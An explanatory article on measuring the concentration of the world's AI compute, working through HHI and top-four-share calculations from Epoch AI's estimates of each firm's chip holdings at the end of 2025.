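# Computing concentration indices for the global stock of AI compute

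## What does a concentration index of AI compute measure?

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence. Most of that arithmetic splits into calculations that can run at the same time, so a chip that works in parallel does it far more effectively than a general-purpose processor, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains. Nvidia makes the best-known AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have their own designs. Developers use many of these chips to do research, train new models and run finished ones. The AI compute stock is the total computing capacity of the AI chips that companies, governments and others hold worldwide at a given date.

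A concentration index reduces the distribution of the global stock of AI compute to one number, which is low when many holders each have a little and high when a few have nearly everything. Economists usually apply such indices to an industry's sales, but some have used shares of output capacity instead, according to *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* (Adajar, Berndt and Conti, 2019). A count of chips is closer to a measure of capacity than of sales. Nobody publishes a full count of who holds the world's AI chips, so an index of compute has to start from estimates, chiefly those of the research group Epoch AI.

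People watch the distribution of chips because controlling them may lead to other kinds of power. The most familiar is commercial power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which access to compute yields better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more data centres. Research groups without this access may be unable to reproduce or challenge what the leading companies claim about their systems. Incumbents may also use their control of compute to hold back new laboratories directly, a concern included in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a structured poll of 272 experts.

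A more drastic argument starts from the fact that large undertakings have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse it. If AI systems come to do most of that work, whoever controls the best systems, and enough hardware to run them in great numbers, needs far fewer people to agree. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes this argument using an invented scenario in which one proposed merger would put 60 percent of the compute behind US AI systems under a single company. It also lists forces that could prevent such concentration. Competition may stay strong enough to put good models in everyone's hands, and those who are behind may catch up.

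Even if the argument is right, an ownership index measures who owns chips, which is different from who has power. Many leading developers own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), so in practice tenants control how some of the large owners' chips are used. A company can also have leverage over the stock without owning any of it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated concentration for each layer of the AI supply chain and found that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory into a working AI chip. This gives TSMC leverage over everyone who wants to buy AI chips.

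### From shares to an index

Write $c_i$ for the computing capacity of holder $i$ and $C$ for the world total. The holder's percentage share is

$$s_i = 100 \times \frac{c_i}{C}$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all $N$ holders' shares:

$$HHI = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2$$

It comes close to zero when very many holders have tiny shares, and it reaches 10,000 when one holder has everything. (Some economists write shares as fractions, and their index then runs from 0 to 1.) The top-four share, or CR4, needs only addition. With the holders ranked from the largest down,

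$$CR4 = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4$$

The effective number of holders turns the HHI back into a head count. It is the number of equal holders that would produce the same index:

$$N_{eff} = \frac{10{,}000}{HHI}$$

In a hypothetical world, five holders have 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent of the stock. The squares of these shares are 1,600, 625, 225, 100 and 100, which sum to an HHI of 2,650. The top-four share is 90 percent. The effective number of holders is 10,000 / 2,650, or about 3.8, so the stock is as concentrated as it would be with slightly fewer than four equal holders. The largest holder's 40 percent share accounts for about 60 percent of the HHI.

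Five equal holders would have an HHI of 2,000. The other 650 points come from inequality and are the sum of the squared differences between the five shares and their average of 20 (400 + 25 + 25 + 100 + 100). Every HHI splits into one part that depends only on the number of holders and another that depends on how unequal their shares are. Measures of income inequality such as the Gini coefficient lack the first part. If two companies each held half the world's chips, their Gini coefficient would be 0, meaning perfect equality, while their HHI would be 5,000.

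Squaring the shares and adding them up gives the probability that two units of computing capacity picked at random have the same holder. In the five-holder world, that probability is 26.5 percent. Ecologists use an identical formula, Simpson's diversity index, to find the probability that two organisms picked at random belong to the same species. Adajar and colleagues point to this index in response to economists who have called it arbitrary to square the shares rather than weight them in some other way.

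The top-four share can't be interpreted this way, and it doesn't reflect how market share is divided among the top four. Conversable Economist's blog post *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) describes an industry with one company at 50 percent, three at 10 percent and twenty at 1 percent. An industry with four companies at 20 percent each would have the same top-four share. The figures below add the same twenty small companies to the second industry to bring its total to 100 percent.

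| Shares (percent) | Top-four share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 10, 10, 10, and twenty of 1 | 80% | 2,820 | 3.5 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, and twenty of 1 | 80% | 1,620 | 6.2 |

The simpler measure is still useful because it needs no information about anyone below fourth place, and the small holders of AI chips are the hardest to trace. Omitting small holders also has little effect on the HHI, since a holder with 1 percent adds a single point. Errors in the largest shares matter more. If the 40 percent holder in the five-holder world really has 41 percent, and one of the 10 percent holders has 9, the index rises by 62 points.

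Albert Hirschman introduced the index in 1945, in square-root form, to study foreign trade, and Orris Herfindahl devised it again in 1950 to study the US steel industry. Morris Adelman added the effective number in 1969, calling it the "numbers-equivalent".

### What counts as high

The usual thresholds for the HHI come from American merger policy. *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines, issued jointly by the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), classifies a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The department's web page *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives 1,000 to 1,800 as the range for moderate concentration. A market of six equal companies would have an HHI of 1,667, just below the upper threshold, and a market of five would have an HHI of 2,000. The upper threshold is a policy judgement, which the agencies set at 1,800 in 1982, raised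 to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023. The FTC has since confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect.

The agencies wrote these numbers to assess mergers in product markets, so 1,800 is only a familiar reference point for chip ownership. In a product market, shares measure something that companies trade, and the market includes its realistic substitutes. The agencies define products broadly enough to include access to assets, so rented computing capacity could qualify. But much of the compute stock never reaches a market, because its owners use it for their own models and services. A high index also has no legal effect by itself. The presumption against a merger applies only when the deal adds more than 100 points to the index and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a company with over 30 percent of the market.

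The economic theory behind the index transfers no better. In one textbook model, several companies sell an identical product at one price, and each chooses its output on the assumption that the others will not change theirs. With the HHI on its 0-to-1 scale, the model gives

$$\frac{\text{variable profit}}{\text{revenue}} = \frac{HHI}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises. A higher index then means fatter margins. The shares in that formula are shares of what companies sell, though, and Adajar and colleagues warn that the link misleads where fixed costs are heavy and the cost of one more unit is low. A company may then charge far above the cost of the last unit merely to recover its investment. That is a fair description of a data centre full of expensive chips. Akimitsu, who uses the 1,800 mark for every layer of the supply chain,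 passes on a related caution from the antitrust literature: concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers, so the number means little without the reason for it.

### The choices behind a share

A concentration index requires a list of shares, and calculating those shares requires first choosing a unit, which chips to include, what counts as a single holder, and a date.

The unit matters because AI chips differ so much in speed. Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of one Nvidia H100. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. Suppose one company holds a million H100s, another holds a million TPUv7s, and nobody else holds any. Each has half the chips, so the HHI by chip count is 5,000. In H100e the split is about 30 to 70, and the index is close to 5,800. The unit could also be electrical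 power or money. Akimitsu's index for cloud computing, 1,410, uses revenue, which Akimitsu labels a proxy for installed capacity. This index leaves out the capacity that cloud companies keep for their own use, and it is hardly affected by a company such as Meta, which owns a very large number of chips but is not a major cloud provider.

An index also needs a rule for which chips count toward the total. *Compute Forecast* includes a chip if it meets set thresholds for processing performance and for performance per unit of chip area. These thresholds are just below the A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021, and admit roughly any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. Epoch AI instead adds up the leading chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. A looser rule raises the world total and gives a larger share to whoever still runs older hardware.

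The choice of what counts as one holder can change the result more than anything else on the list. Merging two holders with shares $a$ and $b$ always raises the HHI by $2ab$. In the five-holder world, merging the two smallest holders raises the index by 200 points to 2,850 and the top-four share from 90 to 100 percent. This matters in practice because Epoch AI puts all customers in mainland China into a single category. In Akimitsu's figures for the developers of leading AI models, the index stays near 500 when calculated by company but is more than 5,000 when the same models are grouped by country.

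The index also depends on two further decisions. The first is whether to credit chips to their owner or to the user who rents them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits the owner. The second is how to treat the residual, the part of the stock that no one can assign to a named holder, which Epoch AI labels "Other". Akimitsu's convention keeps the residual in the world total but leaves its squared share out of the sum, as if it belonged to countless tiny holders. This gives a lower bound. If the last 20 percent of the five-holder world were a residual, the index would be at least 2,450, and at most 2,850 if one hidden holder owned all of it.

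Epoch AI keeps separate records of the compute each owner has accumulated and the compute each acquired in a given quarter. An index of accumulated compute describes the stock and changes slowly, since it still includes chips from earlier years. An index of one quarter's purchases can jump when a single company takes a large delivery.

### Two uncertain numbers in every share

Even after these choices, each holder's share is still an estimate of its own chips divided by an estimate of the world total. Epoch AI builds the world total mainly from chip vendors' reported revenue, estimates of average prices, and disclosed or estimated sales volumes. It then distributes the chips among the large owners and leaves the remainder in "Other".

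An error in the world total changes every share. Suppose the five-holder world contains a tenth more compute than estimated, all of it belonging to a sixth holder left out of the count. Each known share shrinks by a factor of 1.1 and its square by 1.21, so the five known holders contribute 2,190 points to the HHI. The sixth holder, with 9.1 percent of the compute, adds 83. The HHI drops from 2,650 to about 2,270 and the top-four share from 90 to 82 percent, even though all five original estimates of holdings were correct.

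A mistake about one holder can also affect the estimated world total. Assigning chips to the wrong buyer changes only the split. But if a company makes chips for itself and the estimate of its production is too low, both its estimated compute and the world total are too low. For example, if the largest holder has 44 units of compute instead of the estimated 40, and the other four still have 60 between them, the world total is 104. The largest holder's share is then 42.3 percent, rather than the 44 percent it would be if the total were still 100, and the HHI is about 2,760.

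## How are each firm's chips estimated?

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips of each type the designers have sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then splits them among buyers. It bases the split on whatever evidence is available, such as statements by the chip makers, market analysts' estimates, capital spending (capex) or the electrical capacity of data centres. It gives each uncertain input a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the ranges and recalculates the result. The median is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the bounds of a 90% interval.

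The weak point of the estimate differs by firm. Google designs most of its own chips, so it's easy to tell who owns them but hard to tell how many there are. Microsoft buys mainly from Nvidia, whose chips are easy to count but hard to assign to an owner.

### Counting Nvidia's chips

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute. Each quarter it reports its data-centre revenue, split between computing hardware and networking equipment. Computing brought in 111 billion dollars in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then assigns each quarter's revenue to chip models, drawing on executives' statements on earnings calls. For instance, executives said that Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, made up nearly 70 percent of computing revenue in the quarter ending April 2025.

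The next step is to divide revenue by price, but Nvidia has no public price list. The group used press reports and analysts' estimates to put the price of a Hopper chip sold in 2024 at $25,000 to $32,000. For the GB200, the form in which most early Blackwells reached customers, the range is $33,000 to $42,000. Part of the spread comes from Nvidia selling some chips inside complete servers, which means its revenue per chip includes an unknown amount for other components.

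The one good check on the result is a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. (Huang's slide had 6 million Blackwells because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The two errors nearly cancel in the chip count, leaving the model's total only 2 percent short. But a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the shortfall in computing capacity is about 0.9 million H100e, or 7 percent. Epoch AI hasn't resolved the difference. One possible explanation is that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper and slightly weaker Blackwell versions than the model assumes, which would make the true gap in capacity smaller. If the gap is real, the model understates the capacity of companies that depend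 on Nvidia, relative to Google's.

### Dividing Nvidia's chips among its customers

About half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from the hyperscalers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, the five largest US owners of data-centre capacity. Nvidia doesn't publish what each one buys, and many of its direct customers are server makers such as Dell that pass the chips on, but it does estimate how much revenue comes from large end customers as a group. In most quarters of 2025 it attributed about 50 percent to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, since Meta has no cloud business. For the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia switched to a group of five that includes Meta and put its share at slightly over 50 percent. Adding a very large buyer barely changed the percentage, so the hyperscalers' combined share must have fallen.

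Those disclosures establish the total but not each company's portion of it. To divide the total, Epoch AI uses two outside estimates for 2024. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue. The market research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought.

| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, chips bought in 2024 | Omdia, rescaled to a revenue share | Epoch AI, share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI, same, 2025 |
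|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 4.7% | about 5% | 7–8% |

Some of the close agreement between the two sources results from how Epoch AI converted Omdia's chip counts into percentages. It scaled them so that the five companies add up to 45 percent of Nvidia's revenue, a total it chose to be consistent with Bloomberg's. The sources independently agree on the relative size of the buyers, especially that Microsoft bought about twice as much as anyone else. Epoch AI then averaged and rounded the two sets of percentages and divided by 0.88, because data centres brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024.

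The 2025 estimates matter most because, by Epoch AI's figures, about two-thirds of the Nvidia compute that Meta owned at the end of that year had arrived during it. No comparable analyst estimates were available for 2025, so Epoch AI calls that year's column "an exercise in reconciliation". The 2024 shares of Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37 percent. If the large cloud companies accounted for 50 percent, Oracle would have to account for the other 13, far more than other evidence supports. Epoch AI therefore spread the difference by raising the shares of Oracle, Amazon and Google.

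Epoch AI used capex to estimate Oracle's and Meta's shares of Nvidia's sales. Oracle spent about 35 billion dollars in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly half of Meta's 72 billion, which would suggest a 6 percent share. Epoch AI raised this to 7 or 8 percent because Oracle leases its buildings and spends nearly all its capex on equipment. As a check, Oracle's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e installed by September 2025, around half of Oracle's estimated purchases in the first three quarters. That is plausible for a company with one dominant customer, OpenAI, and several others. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent, the fraction of its capex going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which would be odd during an AI building boom. A share of 13 percent avoids this implied fall.

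In the finished 2025 column, the four cloud companies' shares add up to 46 or 47 percent, slightly below the 50 percent that Nvidia reported for most of the year. The weak final quarter probably explains most of the difference.

The estimates for Amazon and Google are the least certain of the five. Their capex is a poor guide to their Nvidia purchases, because both also spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Either company could have bought less from Nvidia as it used more of its own chips. Epoch AI thinks a share of 5 percent or less is unlikely for either, since The Information reported that each had ordered at least 10 billion dollars' worth of Blackwell racks, which alone is about 5 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025. However, customers cancelled or delayed some Blackwell orders when the racks overheated. A share near 15 percent would leave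 too little for Microsoft and Meta.

### Correcting for the hyperscaler discount

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because the largest customers pay less for each one. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for servers than neoclouds do, neoclouds being newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Suppose everyone else pays a price $p$, hyperscalers get a discount $d$, and $h$ is the hyperscalers' share of the market. The average price is then

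$$h \times p(1-d) + (1-h) \times p = p(1-hd)$$

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average gives too few chips, since it actually pays only $p(1-d)$. The correction is the ratio of the two prices:

$$\frac{1-hd}{1-d}$$

If $h$ is one half, a 5 percent discount gives 0.975 / 0.95, or about 1.03, and a 10 percent discount gives 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by this factor. In the formula, $h$ is a share of chips, whereas the one half that Nvidia discloses is a share of revenue, but correcting for this changes the factor by no more than 0.003.

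The correction is small. A group that supplies half of Nvidia's revenue ends up with between 51 and 53 percent of the chips. The correction applies equally to all five companies, so it can't change the order of their Nvidia holdings. However, it shifts chips to them from smaller buyers, which makes the estimated stock slightly more concentrated.

### Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, but it buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Broadcom reported about $20 billion in AI revenue for 2025. Its executives say custom processors make up roughly 65 percent of that, or $13 billion, and analysts attribute about nine-tenths of the $13 billion to Google. So Google spent around $12 billion on TPUs in 2025.

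Epoch AI estimates the price of a chip by adding up the costs of its logic silicon, memory, packaging, and power delivery and assembly, then allowing for Broadcom's profit. If a chip costs $c$ to make and Broadcom's gross margin is $m$, Google pays $c/(1-m)$. Epoch AI's central estimate of the margin is 60 percent, with a range of 50 to 65 percent. A TPUv7 that costs 5,000 dollars to make would sell for 10,000 dollars at a 50 percent margin and about 14,300 dollars at 65 percent, so the same spending would buy 43 percent more chips at the lower margin.

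The estimated mix of versions is another weakness. A TPUv7 sells for about 12,000 dollars and a v6e for about 4,100, and the estimate of how many of each Broadcom produced relies heavily on launch dates and conversations with experts. The method yields roughly 2 million TPUs a year for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI assigns all of them to Google because direct sales to Anthropic apparently began only in 2026.

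Indirect estimates can be far off, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million of them, based on the size of the data centres that Amazon runs for Anthropic and guesses about what fraction of all Trainium2 chips those sites hold. A month later, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI now uses that number. Each chip is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, so the estimate was too high by more than 700,000 H100e, a large error for a company that owns about 2.5 million H100e in all.

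Estimates of the number of older Amazon AI chips range from 200,000 to one million. Each has only about 30 percent of a Trainium2's capacity, so even one million would make up no more than about a fifth of Amazon's custom compute. The model omits the newer Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Trainium estimates.

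AMD's AI chip sales and the buyers of those chips are both hard to estimate. AMD reports data-centre revenue without separating AI chips from ordinary server processors, although it has disclosed that the AI chips brought in over 5 billion dollars in 2024. The only source for who bought them is Omdia, which estimated that Meta took about 50 percent of AMD's main AI chip that year, Microsoft 30 percent and Oracle just over 10 percent. Epoch AI finds it unusual for two buyers to take 80 percent of a product, so it treats these shares as high-end figures. It extends them to 2025 and lets Meta's share vary between 30 and 60 percent. This uncertainty affects the estimate for Meta more than for any other company, since AMD chips make up about a fifth of Meta's compute.

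### xAI and CoreWeave

For two smaller owners, Epoch AI counts chips by data centre. xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, keeps nearly all its chips at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee. Company statements put 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells at the first site, or about 276,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the second site had 110,000 Blackwells by the end of 2025, which brings the total for both sites to about 554,000 H100e. This method counts chips once they are running, while the hyperscalers' figures count them once the maker has booked the sale, so xAI's total is somewhat low by comparison. Outside investors also own part of the second site, which Epoch AI credits to xAI alone.

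CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, disclosed both its chips and its electrical capacity when it filed to go public in March 2025. It had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts (MW) at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. If it retired nothing in between, each new chip needed

$$\frac{360 - 70 \text{ MW}}{250{,}000 - 53{,}000} = \frac{290 \text{ MW}}{197{,}000} \approx 1{,}472 \text{ watts}$$

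Almost all of these were H100s or the closely related H200s, which each draw at most 700 watts. The rest of the power goes to the server and other equipment around the chip. A separate calculation from the design of an H100 server gives 1,454 watts per chip, so the two disclosures are consistent.

In 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power, which rose from 360 to 850 MW. To convert the extra 490 MW into chips, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought Nvidia's models in the same proportions as the market outside China and installed them after a delay that shrank from about three months to five weeks over the year. It estimates that the two main Blackwell chips need 2,080 and 2,258 watts each. On these assumptions, CoreWeave added about 247,000 chips, which need nearly 2,000 watts each on average. This brings its running fleet to 497,000 chips, or 781,000 H100e (90% interval 758,000 to 805,000).

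The group checks this estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. At typical rental prices and 80 percent use, the estimated chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

A second check is less reassuring than Epoch AI suggests. It multiplies CoreWeave's 850 MW by the 864 H100e per megawatt at the Abilene site, which gives 734,000 H100e. That is only 6 percent below the estimate, but it falls outside the 90% interval. The estimate also implies about 919 H100e per megawatt for CoreWeave, when its ratio should be lower than Abilene's. Abilene runs on Blackwells, which get more computing out of a megawatt than Hoppers do, and at least half of CoreWeave's chips are Hoppers. Perhaps Abilene had power to spare when Epoch AI measured it, or perhaps the CoreWeave figure is a little high. Either way, the interval is too narrow, because it allows for errors in the figures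 for Nvidia's sales, the delay and the power needs of Blackwell chips, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave's purchases differed from the market's.

Adding chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed brings the total to about 520,000 chips, or 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI's write-up gives this inventory as 79,000 chips, which would make the total 575,000, but the figure fits better as 79,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes the inventory equals five weeks of new capacity, or about 58 to 80 MW. That is enough for some 26,000 to 38,000 Blackwells, or roughly 65,000 to 97,000 H100e.

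### Holdings at the end of 2025

The table below gives the estimates in millions of H100e, with 90% intervals where Epoch AI's write-ups include them. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rounded and come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), an article on Epoch AI's data.

| Owner | Estimate | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
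| Google | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 | Broadcom's revenue; share of Nvidia's sales |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | – | Share of Nvidia's sales |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | – | Share of Nvidia's sales; Trainium2 disclosure |
| Meta | 2.31 | 1.87–2.84 | Shares of Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Oracle | just over 1 | – | Share of Nvidia's sales; capex |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 | Disclosed chips and megawatts |
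| xAI | 0.55 | 0.55–0.71 | Data-centre capacity |

The rounded figures for the five hyperscalers add up to about 14.3 million H100e, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates of a 71 percent combined share and a world total of about 20 million. Network World wrongly describes Amazon's compute as half AMD and half Trainium. The half that isn't Trainium is Nvidia, and Epoch AI knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon.

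Google's lead over Microsoft looks secure, but it is unclear whether Amazon or Meta is third. The 2.5 million estimate for Amazon lies well inside Meta's interval, and Epoch AI lists Meta ahead of Amazon in one of its summaries. Neither the HHI nor the top-four share depends on which of them is third.

The intervals for individual chip families are wider than those for whole companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google has 3.73 million H100e in TPUs (3.07 to 4.55) and 1.23 million in Nvidia chips (0.95 to 1.58). It estimates that Meta has 1.84 million in Nvidia chips (1.42 to 2.37) and 0.46 million in AMD chips (0.34 to 0.61). The AMD range is the widest relative to its median, from 25 percent below to 34 percent above, which is expected because the figure depends on a single analyst firm's split for the previous year. The uncertainty for TPUs comes from Broadcom's margin and the mix of versions,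 and for Nvidia chips it comes mostly from each buyer's share.

The intervals for company totals are narrower because the simulation draws each chip family independently, so a low draw for one family often offsets a high draw for another. Epoch AI calls this a simplification. If Google's TPU and Nvidia figures were always too high or too low together, Google's interval would widen to about 4.0 to 6.1 million.

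Figures given without an interval are also uncertain. Microsoft's holding is estimated from the same sort of evidence as Meta's Nvidia chips, and an interval of the same relative width would run from about 2.7 to 4.5 million. Epoch AI points out that the errors in different companies' estimates are linked. If Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, all its customers have more, so two companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain.

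### Could one count the data centres instead?

An alternative to this chain of inference is to list every known cluster and add up the chips by operator. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) does this for Nvidia chips, using company filings, press reports and supercomputer rankings. It counts running clusters separately from those still being installed or only announced, and it credits each cluster to its operator, not its tenants. As of 1 July 2026, it counted 460,904 Hoppers and about 120,000 Blackwells in operation.

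Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, and the index covered less than 12 percent of those Hoppers and about 4 percent of those Blackwells. The undercount distorts owners' shares because it is uneven. xAI's first site accounts for 200,000 of the Hoppers in the index, or 43 percent, which would add 1,883 points to an HHI for Hoppers, although xAI's holding in Epoch AI's estimates is about a ninth of Google's. The largest Meta entry is 49,152 chips. xAI has publicised its clusters, while the big cloud companies spread their chips over many sites that they seldom describe.

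The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation on a larger scale. It describes the chips, cost, power needs and owners of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, and covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Such data is better suited to studying the growth of individual systems than to dividing the world's stock among firms. Customs records avoid the visibility problem, but they trace chips to countries rather than firms. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an October 2026 tool that uses these records.

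Cluster lists help with the holders that Epoch AI leaves unnamed. Air Street Press gives exact chip counts for many national machines, such as 23,536 for Germany's JUPITER, and names operators such as Voltage Park, which has 24,000 Hoppers. These holders belong in Epoch AI's residual category, "Other". Epoch AI thinks the most important group in it is neoclouds, which include at least dozens of companies besides CoreWeave. The category also includes businesses that buy chips for their own use, research laboratories, and projects that governments outside the US promote as "sovereign AI". Nvidia attributed about 15 percent of its 2025 AI sales to such projects, but companies own most of them, so they overlap heavily with the neoclouds. Tesla's chips are also in "Other", although the company has disclosed 120,000 H100e of training capacity.

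### Chips outside the count

The world total leaves out some chips because the ownership estimates cover only five designers. Epoch AI believes the designers missing from its sales data together supply less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, but says its research on most of them was shallow.

Of the chips left out of the count, only Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips could change a large owner's share. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Most are probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's capacity. A generous guess of half a million chips, each equal to a fifth of an H100, would add 100,000 H100e, or about 4 percent, to Meta's holding. Microsoft has published little about how many of its Maia chips it uses. The count also excludes Intel's Gaudi, whose sales fell short of the company's own targets, and chips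 from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI separately estimates chips smuggled into China.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, so it may overcount the stock. Its Nvidia data starts in 2022 and it expects a chip to last three to six years, so some of the oldest chips may already be out of use. Sales have grown so fast since 2022 that these would make up only a small part of the stock.

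## What HHI and top-four share do the estimates give?

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 give the global stock of AI compute an HHI of about 1,250 and a top-four share of about 66 percent. Epoch AI publishes neither number, but both are simple to calculate from its estimates. About a sixth of the stock has no named owner, which is the main complication.

### The baseline

The calculation needs a world total that fits the owners' holdings. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their holdings add up to 14.29 million H100e, so the total is

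$$C = \frac{14.29}{0.71} \approx 20.1 \text{ million H100e}$$

The available figures are "just under 3.5 million" for Microsoft and "just over 1 million" for Oracle, so this sum uses 3.45 million and 1.05 million. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies at just over 5 percent of the stock, which the table lists as 1.07 million H100e. The residual is the rest of the stock.

| Holder | Millions of H100e | Share (percent) | Share squared |
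|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 24.8 | 614 |
| Microsoft | 3.45 | 17.2 | 295 |
| Amazon | 2.50 | 12.4 | 155 |
| Meta | 2.31 | 11.5 | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.05 | 5.2 | 27 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.2 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.7 | 7 |
| **Seven named firms** | **15.69** | **78.1** | **1,248** |
| Chinese owners | 1.07 | 5.3 | – |
| Residual | 3.34 | 16.6 | – |
| **World** | **20.1** | **100** | |

The HHI is the total of the last column, 1,248. The top-four share is

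$$CR4 = \frac{4.98 + 3.45 + 2.50 + 2.31}{20.1} = \frac{13.24}{20.1} \approx 65.9\%$$

The Chinese share counts toward the world total but adds nothing to the HHI, because it belongs to many companies. (As a single holder it would add 28 points.)

An HHI of 1,248 gives an effective number of 8.0 holders. Under US merger policy this is moderate concentration, about 550 points below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. Google accounts for almost half of the index and the top four holders for 96 percent. Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI together add only 53 points, so even large errors in their holdings would hardly change the index.

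The HHI of 1,248 is approximate because the 71 percent is rounded. The true value could be anywhere between 70.5 and 71.5 percent, and that range alone allows an HHI from 1,227 to 1,262. Network World has slightly different numbers for two of the owners, 5 million for Google and 2.25 million for Meta, which give an HHI of 1,246. Epoch AI's figures are also medians from a simulation, so they don't necessarily add up. For example, Google's TPUs and Nvidia chips sum to 4.96 million H100e, while the estimate for the whole company is 4.98 million. Readers can download the cumulative holdings from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) and repeat the calculation with unrounded values.

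A more important discrepancy concerns the world total. Epoch AI writes in its newsletter that the five hyperscalers control "about two-thirds" of the world's compute, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. The 71 percent figure was published with a figure of 63 percent for that earlier date. Both newsletter numbers are lower by a similar proportion, as they would be if the world total were 5 or 6 percent larger. If the hyperscalers held exactly two-thirds, the total would be 21.4 million H100e, the HHI about 1,100 and the top-four share about 62 percent. The 71 percent figure is the better baseline because Epoch AI published it with a description of the data behind it, and because it is consistent with the group's separate statement that Google's 5 million H100e are roughly a quarter of the world's compute.

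Nvidia's sales provide another check on the size of the residual. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the five hyperscalers' share of all Nvidia compute at around 60 percent, and assigns roughly a quarter to owners it doesn't track individually. If half of Amazon's compute and nearly all of Microsoft's and Oracle's is Nvidia, the five hyperscalers hold about 8.5 million H100e of Nvidia chips. That implies about 14 million H100e of Nvidia compute in the world, a quarter of which is 3.5 million. The residual in the table, 3.34 million, is close to this, though it should be a little larger than 3.5 million because it also includes some AMD chips.

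### What the undisclosed owners could add

The HHI of 1,248 is a lower bound because it leaves the residual out of the sum of squares. At the other extreme, if one hidden owner held all 3.34 million H100e in the residual, its 16.6% share would add 276 points (16.6 squared) and bring the HHI to 1,524.

So the index stays below 1,800 however the chips are split among the undisclosed owners. But the upper end of that range is implausible, because it assumes that one company owns all of those chips. That company would be the third-largest owner of AI compute in the world, ahead of Amazon and Meta, and would have bought nearly a quarter of the Nvidia compute ever sold without any analyst or journalist noticing.

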